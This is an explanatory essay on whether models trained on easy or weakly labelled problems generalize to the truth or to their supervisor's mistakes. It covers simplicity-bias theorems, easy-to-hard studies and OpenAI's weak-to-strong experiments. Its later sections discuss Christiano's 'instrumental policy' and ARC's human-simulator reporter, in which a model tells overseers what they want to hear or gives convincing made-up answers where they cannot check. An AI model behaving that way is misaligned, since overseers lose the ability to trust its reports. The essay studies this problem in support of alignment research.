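Forgetting carries is simpler than adding correctly, because it omits a step. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies a learner that returns the least complex rule that fits all its data. One kind of rule it considers is the finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. The number of states measures its complexity. An automaton can check a proposed sum by reading its columns from the right, treating each column of two digits to add and one digit of the answer as a single symbol. To check true addition, it needs three states: no carry waiting, a carry waiting, and an error already found. To check addition without carrying, it needs only two, because it doesn't have to track carries. Both automata correctly accept or reject every proposed answer to a carry-free sum. The learner therefore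 returns some two-state automaton, and never true addition, however many carry-free sums it is trained on.

In other cases the truth is simpler than the supervisor's rule. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a rule he called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has the same record under both rules, but 68 + 57 is 125 under addition and 5 under quus. Kripke imagined a skeptic who argues that no fact about someone's past sums settles whether they mean addition by "plus". The case is less troubling for a learner that prefers simpler rules, because applying quus requires knowing how to add as well as knowing the threshold and the other answer. If a supervisor added correctly up to some size and then always wrote 5, such a learner would correctly ignore the supervisor's more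 complicated rule.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a rule. If quus were a basic operation and addition were not, the definition of addition would need the extra clauses. For a neural network, simplicity depends on which functions its design and training make easy to learn, and these may not be the functions people find simple.

Training data can change this too. *In-Context Occam's Razor (2025)* argues that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, prefer simpler explanations of the text they are given. But it also describes transformers that were trained only on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous three, and these had no general preference for simplicity. When given a sequence in which each symbol depended only on the one before, they still predicted from the last three.

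### A theorem about breaking the tie

For one family of problems, researchers have proved which of the fitting rules a network learns. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, consider functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Training covers part of the possible inputs completely and leaves out the rest. In the simplest case, one input, x₂, is always +1 during training. Then 1 − x₂ is always 0, and any function of the form

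f(x) + (1 − x₂) · Δ(x)

fits the training data as well as f does, whatever function Δ is.

If the target is the product x₁ · x₂ and x₂ is fixed at +1, the product equals x₁, so a network could learn either function, but it learns x₁. In general, Abbe and colleagues show that certain networks learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data, where the degree of a term is the number of inputs multiplied together in it. More exactly, these networks put as little weight as possible on terms of the highest degree, then on terms of the next highest, and so on.

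The forgotten carry is an example of this product. Let x₁ be +1 if the sum of the tens digits is even and −1 if it is odd, and let x₂ be +1 if the units produce no carry and −1 if they do. Then x₁ · x₂ is +1 if the tens digit of the answer is even and −1 if it is odd, because a carry flips its parity. The supervisor's reply is x₁. Every easy sum has x₂ = +1, so a network that received these two inputs and was biased toward low-degree functions would learn the supervisor's rule.

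Swapping the two functions gives the opposite result. If the correct answer is x₁ and the supervisor mistakenly reverses it whenever x₂ is −1, the supervisor's rule is the product x₁x₂, and the same preference leads to the truth. Under the theorem, the rule with the lower degree benefits, whether it is the truth or the supervisor's.

The preference comes from how cheaply a network can build each term. The clearest proof is for random features models, networks in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training changes only the last. With d inputs, a typical random feature contains a product of k inputs with a squared coefficient of about 1/dᵏ. Building such a term with coefficient a therefore requires trained weights whose squares add up to about a² · dᵏ. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fitting function with the smallest such total. For the product above, the candidates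 are (1 − α) · x₁ + α · x₁ · x₂, and the cost of each is about

(1 − α)² · d + α² · d².

This is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1). With 15 inputs, ignoring constant factors, α is about 0.06, and it approaches 0 as d grows.

The result requires that the target involve only a fixed number of inputs while the total number of inputs and the number of random features grow without limit. The network's activation function, which transforms each feature, must also not suppress low-degree terms. Abbe and colleagues prove versions for two kinds of linear network with small starting weights, but for transformers they have only experiments. Transformers learned functions very close to the lowest-degree ones when every position could use information from all the others. Other networks showed this pattern less cleanly, particularly at high learning rates.

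One exception matters for language models because most use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with this mask on products of two bits out of 16, with one bit fixed at +1, in eight arrangements. Without explicit position information, α was at most 0.15 in six arrangements but 0.55 and 0.47 in the other two. Adding position information reduced the largest α to 0.17. Even in the two exceptions, the models didn't learn the product. With α = 0.55, changing the fixed bit to −1 makes the output (1 − 2α) = −0.10 times the other bit, which is too close to zero to clearly favor either rule.

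A network can also learn a rule that nobody had in mind. If the target is x₁ · x₂ and training omits only the case where both inputs are −1, the lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the missing case this gives −3, which is not a possible answer.

The preference weakens when there are few irrelevant inputs. When the target was a product of four inputs, one of them fixed, and there were no other inputs, a transformer almost recovered the true product. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the lower-degree answer. Changing the training on purpose can also weaken the preference. In one task, Abbe and colleagues penalized the network for changing its output when the inputs were shuffled. The network then recovered most of a term it had lost without the penalty, and its error on the unseen cases fell from about 8.1 to 0.95. The penalty gave the network information about the target that the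 researchers had but that was missing from the training labels.

Later work found that inputs with only two values are a special case. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) considers multiplication of whole numbers when one of the two factors is always 1 during training, so every example fits both x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. For inputs of ±1, a preference for low degrees would select the second formula. With whole numbers, random features models and transformers sometimes learned it and sometimes learned functions of higher degree. In one case with an exact solution, the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was always 1 during training, yet the model converged to 2/5 · x₁ + 3/5.

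The preference returned when Pushkin and colleagues shrank the random weights toward zero, or when they represented the numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle rather than as integers. So the tie-breaker for the same multiplication problem can depend on how the developer represents the numbers. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the theorem to language models, whose inputs are words and symbols rather than bits and whose preferences also reflect extensive earlier training. The next two sections give reasons to expect such models to favor one rule or the other.

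### Data that would separate the rules

To tell f* from s, a developer needs problems on which they disagree, labeled independently of the supervisor's judgment. In the idealized calculation, each such label favors f* by 99 to 1, so five of them outweigh a prior preference for s of a billion to one. If the rules disagree on a fraction δ = 0.3 of hard problems, finding five useful ones takes about 17 hard problems on average. A real network might also memorize five answers as exceptions, so a developer would want more than five useful problems, and of different kinds.

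The correct answers can come from several sources. A supervisor who forgets to carry when adding 27 and 45 could still get 72 by pouring 27 beans and 45 beans into a bowl and counting them, or by using a calculator. A mathematician may misjudge a conjecture that somebody later proves, but if a computer can check the proof, the label doesn't depend on the mathematician's judgment. An expert may mispredict a program's output, but running the program gives the answer. Researchers who withhold known answers, as in the experiments with MATH problems and chess puzzles, have correct labels from the start.

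A developer who lacks the answer to a hard problem can sometimes use the answer's consequences instead. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen (2026)* describes an experiment with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes at each step according to a fixed table. In Rule 150, a cell's next value depends on whether an odd or even number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are on. The researchers hid part of the table from a small transformer by leaving the outcomes for certain patterns out of the loss. Every method of interpolating between the visible patterns scored 0% on the hidden ones. But in some versions of the training, the model predicted four steps in a row, using its own output from each step as the input for the next, so a wrong value for a hidden pattern could cause errors in later predictions that the loss did include. After training, a classifier could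 recover the hidden outcomes from the transformer's internal states with 94 to 100% accuracy. Similarly, a supervisor who cannot judge one step in a calculation may be able to judge a later result that depends on it.

New labels rule out one wrong rule but leave another that fits the data equally well. ARC explores this with a version of the vault in which a trusted person operates the controls and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened, so the labels are correct even where an observer would be wrong, and a reporter that simulates the observer now gets some of them wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks for every trick a human operator could think of, still matches every label. It fails when an AI system uses a trick that depends on physics no human knows. ARC then lets AI assistants help the operator, and finds another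 simulator that fits the improved labels. Similarly, correct sums up to 1,000 rule out Kripke's quus but not a version with its threshold at 1,001.

The regress can end if the model cannot express the surviving rival rules. Chen and colleagues show that when the correct rule is an automaton with c states, their learner is certain to find it once it has correct labels for every input up to length 2c − 2. They prove this for strings of two symbols, but the limit does not depend on the number of symbols, so strings of up to four columns are enough for the three-state adding machine. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, they prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the complexity of the grammar. A learner with the right preference among rules may still find the correct grammar eventually, but nobody can calculate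 in advance how long the training inputs must be.

Similar guarantees exist for transformers. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds on how long training inputs must be for a transformer to carry a task over to longer ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proved that if two transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, C, they agree on all strings, provided they store numbers with limited precision and have no explicit information about position. An automaton that never returns to a state it has left can track any disagreement between two such transformers. If they disagree on any string, they disagree on one no longer than the automaton's longest path.

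This is consistent with the proof at the start of the section because the theorem requires agreement on every short string, while the easy set contains only those on which the supervisor is right. The two rules already disagree on the short sum 27 + 45, for example. If the supervisor's mistakes begin only at some length greater than C, the theorem does apply, and transformers of the given size cannot express both f* and s, so the tie never arises. But the bound on C can be enormous, since one of its two forms grows exponentially with the size of the network's attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions.

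Henry and colleagues also compare using more examples with using longer ones. When training strings are shorter than C, their bound offers no guarantee for any number of examples. At C, the bound requires a vast number of examples, but that number falls quickly as the strings get longer. With two symbols and C = 15, for instance, going from strings of up to 15 symbols to strings of up to 30 divides the required number by about 19,000. In their experiments, models could also learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones. These results assume that the labels come from the rule the model is meant to learn. If the supervisor labels the long strings, and a transformer of the given size can express s, the same guarantee implies that the model will match s at every length.

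## The view that training on easy problems teaches the truth

Easy labels don't change the odds that the learner's prior assigns to f* and s, so any reason to expect a trained model to carry has to come from the prior. For language models, pretraining may supply that reason. In this first stage of training, developers adjust a network until it predicts an enormous amount of text well. That text includes textbooks, worked solutions and programs at many levels of difficulty, and many sums that require carrying. A pretrained model may therefore be able to add 27 and 45 before it is trained on carry-free sums, because pretraining included data that distinguish the two rules.

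### A skill the model already has

Peter Hase, explaining his own results in an interview on the podcast AXRP, suggested that easy examples push the model toward truthful answers and indicate the subject and level at which it should work. On this account, the knowledge itself comes from pretraining, so if the model can already add, the easy examples only have to show that the user wants correct sums.

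This would also explain why the effect extends to harder problems. Hase and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have an internal representation of whether a statement is true, regardless of how hard the statement is. A few correct answers could then be enough to connect the model's output to that representation. For a network trained from scratch, leaving out the carry is simpler than adding correctly. But a model that already carries would have to suppress that step, which correct labels on easy problems neither reward nor penalize.

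The model might instead learn the skill from the easy examples. In that case, using harder examples, or more of them, should help much more. If the examples only identify the task, neither change should matter much. Ten high-school computer science questions can't cover a college course, so a model that answers college questions better after seeing them must draw mainly on something else. In earlier experiments, networks often failed when a test required them to combine familiar parts in new ways. Hase and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to newer models learning much more in pretraining.

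### How much of the gap easy examples close

Hase and colleagues tested the idea on four collections of questions. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge has multiple-choice science questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 8. They took 1,746 high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8k has grade-school arithmetic word problems.

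They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: grade level, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from recall up to evaluation), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how little probability smaller language models assigned to the correct answer. No collection of questions had all seven, and the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Even so, by nearly every measure of difficulty, models did worse on harder questions.

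Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The simplest method was in-context learning, where they put eight or ten solved examples before each test question and left the parameters unchanged. They also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations and, separately, fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added parameters. They normally used 160 examples for each of these two methods.

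To compare easy with hard training data, they defined the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on the same hard test questions. The model is given easy examples in the first case, hard examples in the second and none in the third. If these accuracies were 58%, 60% and 40%, easy data would recover 18 of the 20 points gained from hard data, and the SGR would be 90%.

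| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| School science, by expert rating | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| School science, by kind of thinking | levels 1–2 | levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
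| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The range of 70% to 100% comes from these in-context results. On the MMLU questions, the SGR was near 100% for versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The estimates vary widely in precision. The result for science by grade is precise, but the interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%. For StrategyQA and MMLU, the evidence that easy examples recovered anything falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.08 for both). The ratio is unstable when hard examples add little to accuracy, because its denominator is then close to zero. An SGR of 100% means only that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and the model may still do badly on hard questions.

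The effect of very small amounts of data supports elicitation more directly. On GSM8k problems of all difficulties, Llama-2 scored 4.8% when told to reason step by step without examples, and 56.2% when given eight worked examples. Eight word problems are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave 52.6%, so more examples didn't help, although the training method also differed.

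Learning how to format answers doesn't fully explain why the examples helped the model. The researchers tested this explanation with questions a small child could answer, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, in the same format as the real ones. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples the model saw. On AXRP, Hase estimated that the trivial questions accounted for roughly half of the benefit, though the estimate was quite noisy.

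Transfer weakened when the examples were much easier than the test. The SGR on college questions was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues found easy examples only slightly worse than medium ones when they used the other measures of difficulty.

### When clean easy labels beat noisy hard ones

Hase and colleagues also compared easy and hard training sets, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same budget, the linear classifier usually did better on hard questions when it was trained on easy data.

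In another test they mislabeled p% of the easy MMLU questions and 2p% of the hard ones. Once p reached about 10%, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data. They specified only the rate of wrong labels, not a rule that produced them, so the noise resembles slips rather than systematic errors. The experiment supports collecting easy data when hard labels are unreliable, but it doesn't show what a model would do with a supervisor who always forgets the carry.

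Hase said on AXRP that training on more clean easy data usually kept improving accuracy on hard questions, and that his group couldn't make the model overfit to it. In OpenAI's experiments with labels from weaker models, by contrast, results seemed to depend on when training stopped. A model drifting toward a rival rule should eventually do worse on hard questions, so the fact that accuracy didn't decline is mild evidence against such drift. But the training sets Hase's group used were small and contained no mistakes that a rival rule could explain.

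### Judging a solution instead of finding it

A model trained on easy problems might also learn to recognize correct solutions to harder ones, even if it can't learn to produce them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained a reward model, a network that scores proposed solutions, on problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, then used it to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. The model that wrote the solutions had also trained only on the easier levels.

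Judging is likely to transfer further than solving, for two reasons. First, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying two proposed factors is easy. Second, each step in a long solution may be no harder than those in an easy problem, so a judge that learned to check steps on easy problems can apply the same checks more often on a hard one. The researchers trained one kind of judge on labels for individual steps and another only on whether the final answer was correct. The second kind still agreed more with the first than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, which suggests that it too had learned to assess the reasoning.

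One level 5 problem shows how this can help. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway at the same speed, so the hallway is 10 meters long. Among many sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 meters because they mixed up the units, and only 99 gave 10, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The researchers added up the judge's scores for all the solutions with the same answer, which gave the correct answer a total of 23.7 and the wrong one 11.3.

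A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from all five levels, when a judge chose among 1,024 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 256 solutions reached 46.0%. The researchers report that the judge's advantage over voting was larger on the harder problems.

They also used judges to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce solutions that score well. This training improved results on hard problems only slightly. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, with one answer per problem, for two sets of training solutions that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote in place of human demonstrators.

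| Training solutions | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 | before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| From GPT-4 | after | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| From ChatGPT | before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| From ChatGPT | after | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The model in the last row scored 34.0% on the whole test, the paper's other headline figure, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But judging by the accuracies, about 262 of the 500 problems are hard, so reinforcement learning added roughly seven correct answers on hard problems in the first case and three in the second. Most of the improvement came from the levels for which people had supplied labels. In one run with another algorithm, accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7% when the judge scored solutions at every level.

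However, correct answers to hard problems did no better. In a comparison that started from GPT-4's solutions, reinforcement learning with the answers to easy problems led to 14.1% on hard ones, compared with 10.7% with the answers to all problems and 9.2% with only the hard answers. A model that seldom solves a hard problem learns little from its answer, so this result reflects the weakness of the model as much as the value of easy data.

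The method also worked on programming problems, within limits. After training on introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt and 10.7% when a judge chose among 16 programs. For competition problems, the figures were 1% and 3%. Even a perfect judge could have reached only 8% on the competition problems, because none of the 16 programs was correct for the remaining 92%.

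A judge faces the same ambiguity as a solver if the easy problems lack a kind of step that hard ones need. A step checker trained only on sums without carries could learn to approve a column whenever the digit written below is the last digit of the sum of the two digits above. It would then approve 62 as the answer to 27 + 45. Training on competition problems at levels 1 to 3 more plausibly transfers to harder ones, since the two groups presumably share many algebraic steps.

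### How far models have moved since

Both studies describe models that are now well out of date. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, with only 4 billion parameters, scores 71.6% on MATH500 before any further training and 79.8% after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checked answers. The 34-billion-parameter model of 2024 needed a judge and 1,024 attempts to reach 52.5%. A researcher who wants to study what happens beyond a current model's ability would need problems much harder than those in levels 4 and 5 of MATH.

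The newer experiment also strongly suggests elicitation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the same model's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it much Python, so they more likely made it better at using skills it already had, though a general improvement in careful reasoning could have contributed.

### No rival rule, and perhaps no new answers

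Neither of the two 2024 studies gave the model a chance to learn a rule based on a supervisor's systematic errors. The researchers counted only correct answers to hard questions, and had no particular supervisor whose wrong answers they could compare with the model's.

Their results rule out some crude forms of imitation. Someone with only third-grade science would do badly on college questions, and so would a model that copied this person's answers. Llama-2 still got 57% of the available benefit from third-grade examples. But little in the examples would have led it to imitate a third-grader, because correct answers to simple questions look the same whoever writes them. A model might behave differently if its training labels included recurring mistakes, or if the prompt made the supervisor's limits obvious.

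Pretraining text may also have included answers to the hard test questions. Hase and colleagues could not verify that the models' training text excluded their test questions, and they warn that some results might reflect memorized answers. The measured accuracy would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that a model can help with problems nobody has solved. Having learned physics might help a model with such a problem even if remembering the answer to one college physics question would not. They recommend using tests that are private or newer than the training text.

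Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hase on AXRP, suggested that if easy examples work only because the model already knows how to do the hard task, the experiments may be little guide to tasks that are new to it. He also offered a more hopeful reading, that models might know a great deal they don't yet show. Hase replied that the results are promising when people have a capable model and need to direct it toward one task rather than another, but less informative when nobody knows whether the model can do the task at all.

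### When models decide what counts as hard

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion with a different design. They ranked questions by how thousands of language models had answered them, ignoring human opinion. Their method comes from educational testing and estimates a difficulty β for each question and an ability θ for each model, such that

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

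A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 higher, the chance is about 88%. The estimates for MATH used the results of 4,437 models on 1,324 problems. The researchers divided each of six collections into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

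Most gains appeared in groups close in difficulty to the training group. They shrank as the gap grew, and over large gaps accuracy sometimes fell below the same model's accuracy without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring groups but poorly from about the middle of the difficulty scale upward. There was almost no transfer in either direction on the school science questions. On GSM8k, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models and very small for the Llama models.

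Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated transfer, partly because human measures of difficulty fail to separate the questions a model finds easy from those it finds hard. In their data, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8k but −0.08 on MATH, so a group of questions that people consider hard can contain many that models find easy. Comparing only two or three levels of difficulty may also hide a decline that appears across ten.

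But in the problem that motivates this research, the supervisors are people, and the questions they can label reliably may not be the ones most models get right. A strong result using human measures of difficulty and a weak one using model measures could both be correct, because the first concerns questions that people can't label reliably and the second concerns questions that are too hard for the model.

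The two studies also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues divided the benefit of easy data by the benefit of hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its own earlier performance. Hase's main model had only general pretraining, so a few examples could make a large difference. Kordi's models had already been trained to follow instructions, which leaves less for easy examples to elicit, so the elicitation view would predict small gains.

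This view wouldn't predict a loss of accuracy, though fine-tuning can cause one for other reasons. In *Where and What to Reward?*, fine-tuning on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.6% to 65.8%. But such losses don't by themselves explain why accuracy in Kordi's experiments fell further as the gap in difficulty widened. That pattern is still evidence against the claim that fine-tuning on easy data works equally well at every difficulty.

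### Easy problems with automatically checked answers

Recent experiments avoid fallible supervisors by using a program to check the answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. Every reward is then based on f*, so a failure on hard problems can't come from learning a supervisor's mistakes.

Easy problems often help little in this setting. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 hard problems, with or without 256 easy ones, and counted a hard problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress, but the model then leveled off below the one trained on hard problems alone. *Chart-RL* (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about charts. With easy training tasks, accuracy on those tasks soon reached about 90% and stayed there, while scores on two separate benchmarks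 fell by about 1%. With hard training tasks, accuracy started at 20% and kept rising, as did the benchmark scores.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found that, for a fixed number of labels, a model gains most from the problems that were hardest for it at the start. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for training on only the 5,399 hardest problems in a large mathematics collection. In competitive programming, *DRIVE* (2025) reports that training on a single problem had almost no effect on others, but that learning a hard one could improve performance on other hard ones.

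Easy problems probably soon stop providing information, because once nearly every attempt succeeds, there is little left to reinforce. A problem that the model never solves also gives it no successful attempt to reinforce, and practice on unrelated easy problems may not change that. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming problems that strong pretrained models had failed in every attempt. Some became solvable, but only after hundreds or thousands of training steps, and then suddenly. There wasn't always a series of easier problems leading up to them, and loosely related problems could fail to help.

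These failures limit the elicitation view more than they contradict it. The view claims that easy examples bring out skills a model already has, and these experiments deliberately include problems the model can't yet solve. Easier material can still help with such problems if it is close enough to the target. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in easier forms, then raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became solvable this way, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

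## The view that training teaches the supervisor's rule

In the reinforcement learning experiments above, a program checked the answers, so every reward followed the truth rule. When people write the labels, the labels follow the supervisor's rule, even on easy problems where the two rules agree. Training then rewards a model for matching what the supervisor wrote, so a model that learns to predict the supervisor has learned the task it was trained on. If the supervisor never carries, the correct prediction of their answer to 27 + 45 is 62.

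Pretraining also prepares a language model to learn the supervisor's rule. Much of its training text records what people believed, including their mistakes, and a model that anticipates those mistakes predicts the text better. A model that can add can presumably also work out what someone who forgets to carry would write, so pretraining may supply both the correct rule and the supervisor's. Once a few systematic errors enter the training set, copying them lowers the loss, which is why ten of them shifted the odds so far in the earlier likelihood calculation.

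### Telling people what they want to hear

In 2021, some months before the ARC report on the diamond in the vault, Paul Christiano proposed experiments to test this worry. His post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, asks whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will stay honest where they can't. The model might instead follow what he calls the instrumental policy, telling people what they want to hear. This policy closely resembles ARC's human simulator.

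Christiano's main example is a language model that predicts both English and French text but has seen few translations. People want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Suppose they can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and definitions against a dictionary, but cannot judge tone. The model must know something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. Researchers would train it on grammar and definitions, then ask bilingual speakers to grade its answers about tone. Since tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano prefers to compare two models on the same category, one trained on that category and one not.

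He expected the plain version to fail and suggested also training the model to give plausible answers in every category. People who can't judge tone can still provide this training, because they can recognize an answer that has nothing to do with tone, such as a dictionary definition.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
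| Training rewards plausible answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Training rewards accurate answers | yes | yes | no |

After this training, the remaining candidates give either true answers about tone or convincing made-up ones. Training has also forced the model to give true answers in the other two columns, so giving true answers in all three may be the easiest thing to learn.

Christiano wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalize better from a thousand, because the case that concerns him has only a few big steps in difficulty. People answer the easiest questions quickly and the next ones after careful thought. On harder questions, careful people err but a thorough analysis catches the error, and the hardest are questions people never get right. A model has to make the step to this last group after seeing very few other steps.

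He put the chance of a strong positive result on the translation task at "maybe ~50%". Even with that result, he would worry that pretraining might have helped make the model honest on this task but would not help on questions that no human can answer, since nobody has written down the answers. Honest answers about French sentences closely resemble text the model saw in pretraining, while convincing nonsense does not. A cleaner test would use a model that plays a game such as StarCraft and must explain what is happening without having read anything about the game.

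Christiano did not expect the instrumental policy to appear in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, though he thought it would eventually become a severe problem. If such a model failed the test, the cause would probably be more ordinary. If it passed, the instrumental policy would become the main remaining reason for pessimism. A good result from a weak model is therefore little evidence about this danger. But he was also skeptical of anyone who accepted that current models failed and still expected future ones to succeed merely because they would be smarter.

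### Strong models with weak supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested what happens when the labels do contain the supervisor's mistakes. The OpenAI researchers used small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its accuracy as a ceiling.

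Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor).

All three terms are accuracies measured against the truth. PGR is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 for a student that does as well as if all its labels had been correct. In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%, labeled pictures for a much stronger network. The student scored 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of about 0.42.

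The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, common sense, ethics and science, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered less. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

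If a model simply learned its supervisor's rule, these numbers would all be near zero. Most aren't, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view. But the students trained only briefly and on limited data. The OpenAI researchers note that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor.

Students did move toward the supervisor's rule. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The fall can't have come from memorizing repeated examples, so the student was probably learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the chatbot task. But finding that peak requires the correct answers, which a developer with a weak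 supervisor doesn't have.

### How much students copy

The researchers also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. It was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student can beat its supervisor and still copy most of its mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly. The student agrees with it on 95% of those and on 60% of the ones it gets wrong. Then

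student's accuracy = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%

agreement = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5%.

The student is 8.5 points more accurate than the supervisor, yet it repeats three in five of the supervisor's errors.

Two models can make the same errors without one imitating the other. On a yes/no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, and a confusing question may mislead both for the same reason. Matching errors are stronger evidence of imitation on problems with many possible wrong answers, such as sums.

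Better evidence comes from experiments that kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only their pattern. One experiment used the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The researchers trained weak supervisors on some of these features and students on all of them, so a student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random flips to one weak supervisor's labels, students recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy. They had filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. The forgotten carry illustrates the same distinction between slips and systematic errors.

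In an extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question giving the weak supervisor's answer, which the students could copy just by reading the question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students had learned to repeat the supervisor's answer.

But larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that a smaller model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit, at least with limited data. This is good news only if human mistakes are equally hard to fit, and the researchers warn that they may not be. Pretraining gives a language model much more opportunity to learn how people go wrong than how small neural networks do. Future models will probably predict human judgments very well, so experiments with small supervisors may make the problem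 look easier than it is.

A change to the training objective reduced the copying. The researchers gave part of the weight in the loss, up to three quarters for the largest students, to the student's own current answers, treated as if they were certain. This rewards a student for keeping its answer when a label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student already tends toward the true answer. If the student tends to predict the supervisor's answer instead, the added term would presumably strengthen that tendency. When the question included the supervisor's verdict, average PGR with this method was only about 5%, with a wide margin of error.

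Learning from mistaken labels need not erase what a model knows. On a selection of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the student's internal activations reached 72% accuracy before the student had trained on weak labels and 78% afterward. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels, despite their mistakes, therefore made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations. But the classifier needed correct labels, so this doesn't yet help a developer who has none.

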